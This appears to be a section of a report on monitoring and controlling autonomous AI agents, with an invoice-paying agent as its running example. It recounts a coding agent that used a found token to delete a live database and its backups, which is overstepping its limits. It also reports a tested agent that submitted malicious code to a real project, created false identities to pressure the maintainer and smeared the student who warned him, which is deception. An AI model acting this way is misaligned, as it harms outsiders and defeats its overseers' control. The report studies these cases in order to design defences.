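Monitors work best with complete records, but for an accounts-payable agent these contain bank details, private emails and perhaps passwords. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists detailed audit logs among the basic parts of an agent system and calls for redacting them and including less personal data where privacy requires it. These aims conflict when redaction removes details that a monitor needs as evidence.

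Zavrak's detector did much worse on new tasks without the content of tool calls and results. Ordinary redaction should weaken detection less, because it removes only items such as account numbers and passwords. But some monitors, including AScope, depend on those items. If the log has already replaced every password with the same blank label, AScope can't check whether the secret that a script read is the one it later sent out.

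One solution is to replace each secret with a code computed from the secret and a key that only the logging system holds. The same account number always produces the same code, so a monitor can connect the record the agent read with the email it sent, without revealing the number to anyone who reads the log. The match fails if the agent encodes or splits the number before sending it. A company could therefore let the monitor examine the full text in real time, store only the redacted version long term, and keep an encrypted original for a few weeks in case of an investigation.

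Neither arrangement removes the risk entirely. The monitor now handles the secrets, so access to it should be restricted. Its alerts should not include whole messages, because sending a stolen password to a shared inbox would repeat the leak.

### Provoking false alarms

Any control that can stop an agent gives an outsider a way to stop it. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could block legitimate users by triggering false alarms in safety filters. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a coding agent that rates the risk of its own actions. The agent rated no ordinary actions as high-risk in normal work, but it rated some as high-risk after reading hostile text in a project's files. Those ratings would have blocked legitimate work.

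If each suspicious email paused the accounts-payable agent, the attacker could disrupt it without fooling anybody, just by sending emails full of obvious hidden instructions. At the illustrative costs used earlier, 100 false alarms a day would cost £2,500 if the company paused a session each time and £200 if it only slowed the session down. A single email could stop payments for the whole company if one alarm were enough to pause them.

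This is another reason to match the response to the evidence. A suspicious email justifies holding that email, but pausing the agent should require a sign that its behaviour has changed, such as a proposed payment to an unknown account. The company should block the sender only if it has verified who sent the message. Otherwise an attacker could forge a supplier's address and get the real supplier blocked.

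Rate controls have the same weakness. In the control stack for the £4,200 invoice, the software reserves the money from the day's £5,000 allowance before the clerk phones the supplier. A forged invoice for that amount would never be paid, but it would tie up most of the allowance until the clerk dealt with it, and genuine invoices above £800 would have to wait. The software can avoid this by releasing the reservation when it sends a payment to the clerk and reserving the money again only after the clerk approves.

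## What the controls miss when agents act on their own

Many controls are designed to detect signs of an attacker, so an agent that goes wrong on its own can pass them. Others evaluate one call at a time or cover only some of the routes by which the agent can act. This leaves five gaps: a single irreversible call, a series of steps that are acceptable individually but harmful together, harm the agent chooses without an attacker, an effect that appears in a later session, and action outside the boundary the operator monitors.

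### A single irreversible call

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate system for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent also deleted the backups stored with the database.

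Railway, the company that hosted the database, confirmed the deletion. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a delete command straight to Railway's API. Nobody had asked for a deletion, but the agent treated it as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The API ran the command immediately, whereas Railway's dashboard would have held the same deletion for 48 hours.

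Of the four families, output controls had the best chance of preventing the deletion. There was no hostile text for an input filter to catch, and a single call would not have exceeded a rate limit. An anomaly monitor could have raised an alarm when the agent picked up a token that nobody had given it for the task. But the deletion took nine seconds, so the monitor would have had to pause the agent automatically to stop it in time.

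Among the output controls, a filter on outgoing data would have found only a token being sent to the company that issued it. An action gate could have held the command in either the coding agent or Railway's API. A gate in the agent would have had to recognise the web request as a deletion. One in the API would have stopped the command whichever program sent it, without needing a model to interpret it.

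According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane saw the surrounding systems as a bigger factor than the model's decision, and PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway later recovered all the data and changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours.

### A harmful series of acceptable steps

A gate that checks each call separately can approve every step of an attack. Cai and colleagues give an invented example with three agents. A planning agent follows an instruction hidden in an outsider's email. It asks a second agent to fetch employees' addresses from the staff database and a third to message those employees through the company's email. Looking up colleagues and emailing them are both ordinary work, but together they deliver a phishing campaign from inside the company.

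Writing a rule for every dangerous sequence isn't practical. With 20 tools, an agent can make 20³ = 8,000 different sequences of three calls, before counting the different inputs each call can take. Monitors that link the steps, such as AScope, help but often can't reconstruct the whole attack.

It is easier to check the step where the harm happens. In this example, a message to the whole staff could require approval whenever the original request came from outside the company. The software would have to pass the request's origin from agent to agent, because the agent that sends the message would otherwise receive only another agent's request. Dividing the work among three agents gave no protection, because the second and third did what the first asked.

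### Harm that the agent chooses

The best-documented case of an agent choosing to do harm comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. In a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise, it asked agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes unusually permissive conditions. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, partly so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the safeguards developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The instructions did not prohibit deceiving people or using the internet for other purposes. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its scope, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs without that error.

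In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student, Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer about the code, and that the agent tried to discredit Demir from another account. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

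No attacker was involved, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to finish the exercise. The next table shows what information each kind of control would have had. Apart from the network alert, the entries are inferences from AISI's account.

| Control | Evidence available | Could it have acted in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Input controls | AISI's instructions, public web pages, the maintainer's replies | Unlikely: no hostile text started the attack |
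| Action gates | Calls to create accounts, submit code and post comments | Yes, if the gate had a rule that only the simulated network was in scope |
| Data controls | Messages and files addressed to outsiders | Yes, if they allowed downloads from approved sites but no uploads |
| Rate controls | A small number of accounts, comments and code changes | Unlikely, although a limit on running time might have ended the attack sooner |
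| Anomaly controls | Unusual network traffic | Too late: the alert came after the agent had submitted the code |

AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, on the morning of 28 July. AISI then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so almost all of the delay was in noticing it. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test.

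#### Why better information might not have helped

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. One remedy would be to tell the agent that they are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by returning the model to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. They gave it a summary of its earlier work and up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then continued with simulated tools, so it could do no real damage.

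Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 statements in place. When it was asked directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. An operator therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether its plan is acceptable, because the agent may give the right answer and carry out the plan anyway.

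The agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. They think the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it complete its task. In a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Claude Code's original gate never received the agent's words, so it should be less vulnerable.

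Other models behaved similarly in a wider test of 100 simulated scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures for the newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test. They might behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra might behave differently with real tools, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. All these rates also come from difficult cybersecurity exercises, and an agent that pays invoices may seldom face a comparable temptation.

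### Effects in a later session

An agent's mistake can outlast the conversation where it began. In the July test, the software periodically replaced the record of the agent's work with a summary the model had written. That summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services, so the agent resumed work from a false description that no outsider had planted. A filter that searches for hidden instructions would not flag these words.

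Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the misleading words in the summary with neutral ones in all their experiments, but Mythos 5 still attacked. The summary still described an attack in progress, which may have led the model to continue it.

Agents can also leave information in places the operator doesn't control. One agent in AISI's test posted public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. The messages included instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Erasing the agents' stored notes between runs would not have removed those messages.

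Chu's survey found no published defence for several kinds of delayed attack, but an operator can limit the effect of old notes. Suppose the accounts-payable agent saved a note in March that the finance director had approved early payment for one supplier. In May, the payment tool should ignore the note and look up the current approval in the accounting system. The note can still remind the agent to ask, but it can't authorise anything. This works whether the note was hostile, mistaken or out of date.

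### Action outside the monitored boundary

A sandbox protects the systems that the operator has isolated from the agent. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines isolated from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. This protected AISI, but not the people who received malicious code, because they were on the open internet, which the agents had permission to reach.

The real boundary may also differ from the intended one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four other cybersecurity incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Before each run, the operator could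 check for such an error by attempting a connection that should fail, and cancel the run if it succeeds.

An agent can also get around its permission limits by asking another agent to act for it. For example, an accounts-payable agent that isn't allowed to release large sums can ask a treasury agent to release them. The treasury agent's log will then show a normal request from a trusted source. To prevent this, the treasury agent's payment tool should check the original requester's permissions as well as the treasury agent's.

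The PocketOS case shows the same weakness within a single product. Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours on one route but not on another. An operator should list every route to a serious action and put the check where those routes meet, which for a deletion is the storage service.

### Measures that do not depend on recognising harm

AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. An operator can prevent much of this harm without deciding whether any particular action is malicious.

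Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest that physical and technical obstacles matter. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mainly cited a practical obstacle in their reasoning. Newer Claude models and the other two OpenAI models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Removing an obstacle could therefore lead to more attacks by the first three models.

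#### Reversible operations

A reversible operation keeps the old state for a while. For example, deleting a file moves it to an archive, and changing a supplier's account number keeps the previous one. The agent must not have permission to empty the archive, or it could cause the same loss with two calls instead of one.

Backups need the same separation. The command that deleted PocketOS's database also made its backups appear unavailable, and Railway has since started delaying the deletion of backups too. It also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster.

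Some actions can't be reversed. Nobody can make an outsider forget a secret, and a payment may come back only if the recipient cooperates.

#### Delayed commitment

An irreversible action can often be delayed. When a customer deletes a volume (a unit of storage), Railway's software schedules the deletion for later, and the customer can cancel it before then. Abdelwahab shows a simplified version of the program that does this.

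A delay works only if somebody checks before it ends. If an agent requests a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday and the delay is 48 hours, the data disappears at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday. The delay should therefore be longer than the longest period without a check, and the software should alert a person when the delay begins. The accounts-payable agent's ten-minute queue is long enough for an automatic monitor to check a payment, but a large payment to a new account could wait until the next working day.

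Railway also lets customers collect several changes and review them together before any takes effect. Checking the combined result can help the reviewer spot a harmful series of steps.

#### Short-lived and narrow credentials

A credential can be limited in what it permits and how long it lasts. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project, down to a single environment within it. The command to delete PocketOS's live database would have failed if the token had covered only the staging environment or had expired before the agent found it.

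Railway already offered narrow tokens, but Abdelwahab acknowledges that its design made it easiest to create a token with too much access. Operators should make narrow tokens the default and remove old tokens from any computer where an agent runs, because the agent can use any token it can read.

Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and has a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab's claim that this design makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

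#### Separated duties

Separation of duties means that whoever proposes an action can't also approve it. This rule stopped the malicious code in July, because the agent could submit a change to the project but only the maintainer could accept it.

As the false identities show, several accounts that support a change may all belong to one agent, which weakens such a control. An approval system therefore has to verify who the approvers are rather than count them. AISI also notes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

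The clerk's approval of new bank details separates duties in the same way. This separation works only if the accounts-payable agent has no permission to create user accounts in the accounting system. Otherwise, the agent might be able to create its own approver.

#### A stop control outside the agent's reach

A stop control has to work even if the agent ignores it, so an instruction to the model is not enough. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 statements, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

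The company could stop the accounts-payable agent in five steps, using an administrator's account that the agent can't access:

1. Cancel its credentials at the bank, the accounting system and the mail server.
2. Block its network connections.
3. Stop its processes and those of any helper agents.
4. Cancel payments in the queue and any jobs it has scheduled.
5. Search for accounts, messages or files that it has left elsewhere.

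Cancelling credentials first stops any helper agent the company has overlooked from continuing to pay with them. The last step may need outside help. After the July incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had contacted.

The company should practise these steps on a test system, because an untested stop control may miss a process or take too long. Even a good stop control limits only the harm that comes after someone uses it, so it would have made no difference to a deletion that took nine seconds.

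### The cost in usefulness

All these measures can make an agent less useful. People use agents because they work quickly and without supervision, and waiting for a timer, a new credential or an approver removes some of that advantage. The measures can also cause problems for others. Automated scripts had relied on Railway's API to carry out each command immediately, and a script that needs storage freed at once will now have to wait. AISI had given its exercises internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, so removing that access completely would make the tests less realistic.

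The usual reply is that operators can reserve the strict measures for high-impact actions. Railway's principle is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Suppose the accounts-payable agent takes 1,000 actions a week, of which 10 could cause a serious loss. At five minutes each, reviewing all of them would take about 83 hours, but reviewing only those 10 would take 50 minutes. AISI is taking a similar approach by building finer network controls meant to limit what agents can reach while keeping the tests realistic.

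This reply works only if the operator can identify high-impact actions in advance. A command's name is a poor guide to its impact. The same deletion can be trivial in a test system and disastrous in a live one, so the operator's rules have to take the target into account. They also have to limit the combined total of small actions, since an agent can split a large payment into several small ones.

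Some high-impact actions are too urgent to delay. A security agent that finds an intruder on a server can't wait until the next working day to act. The operator can let it disconnect the server immediately, because staff can reverse that, but require approval before it wipes the disk.
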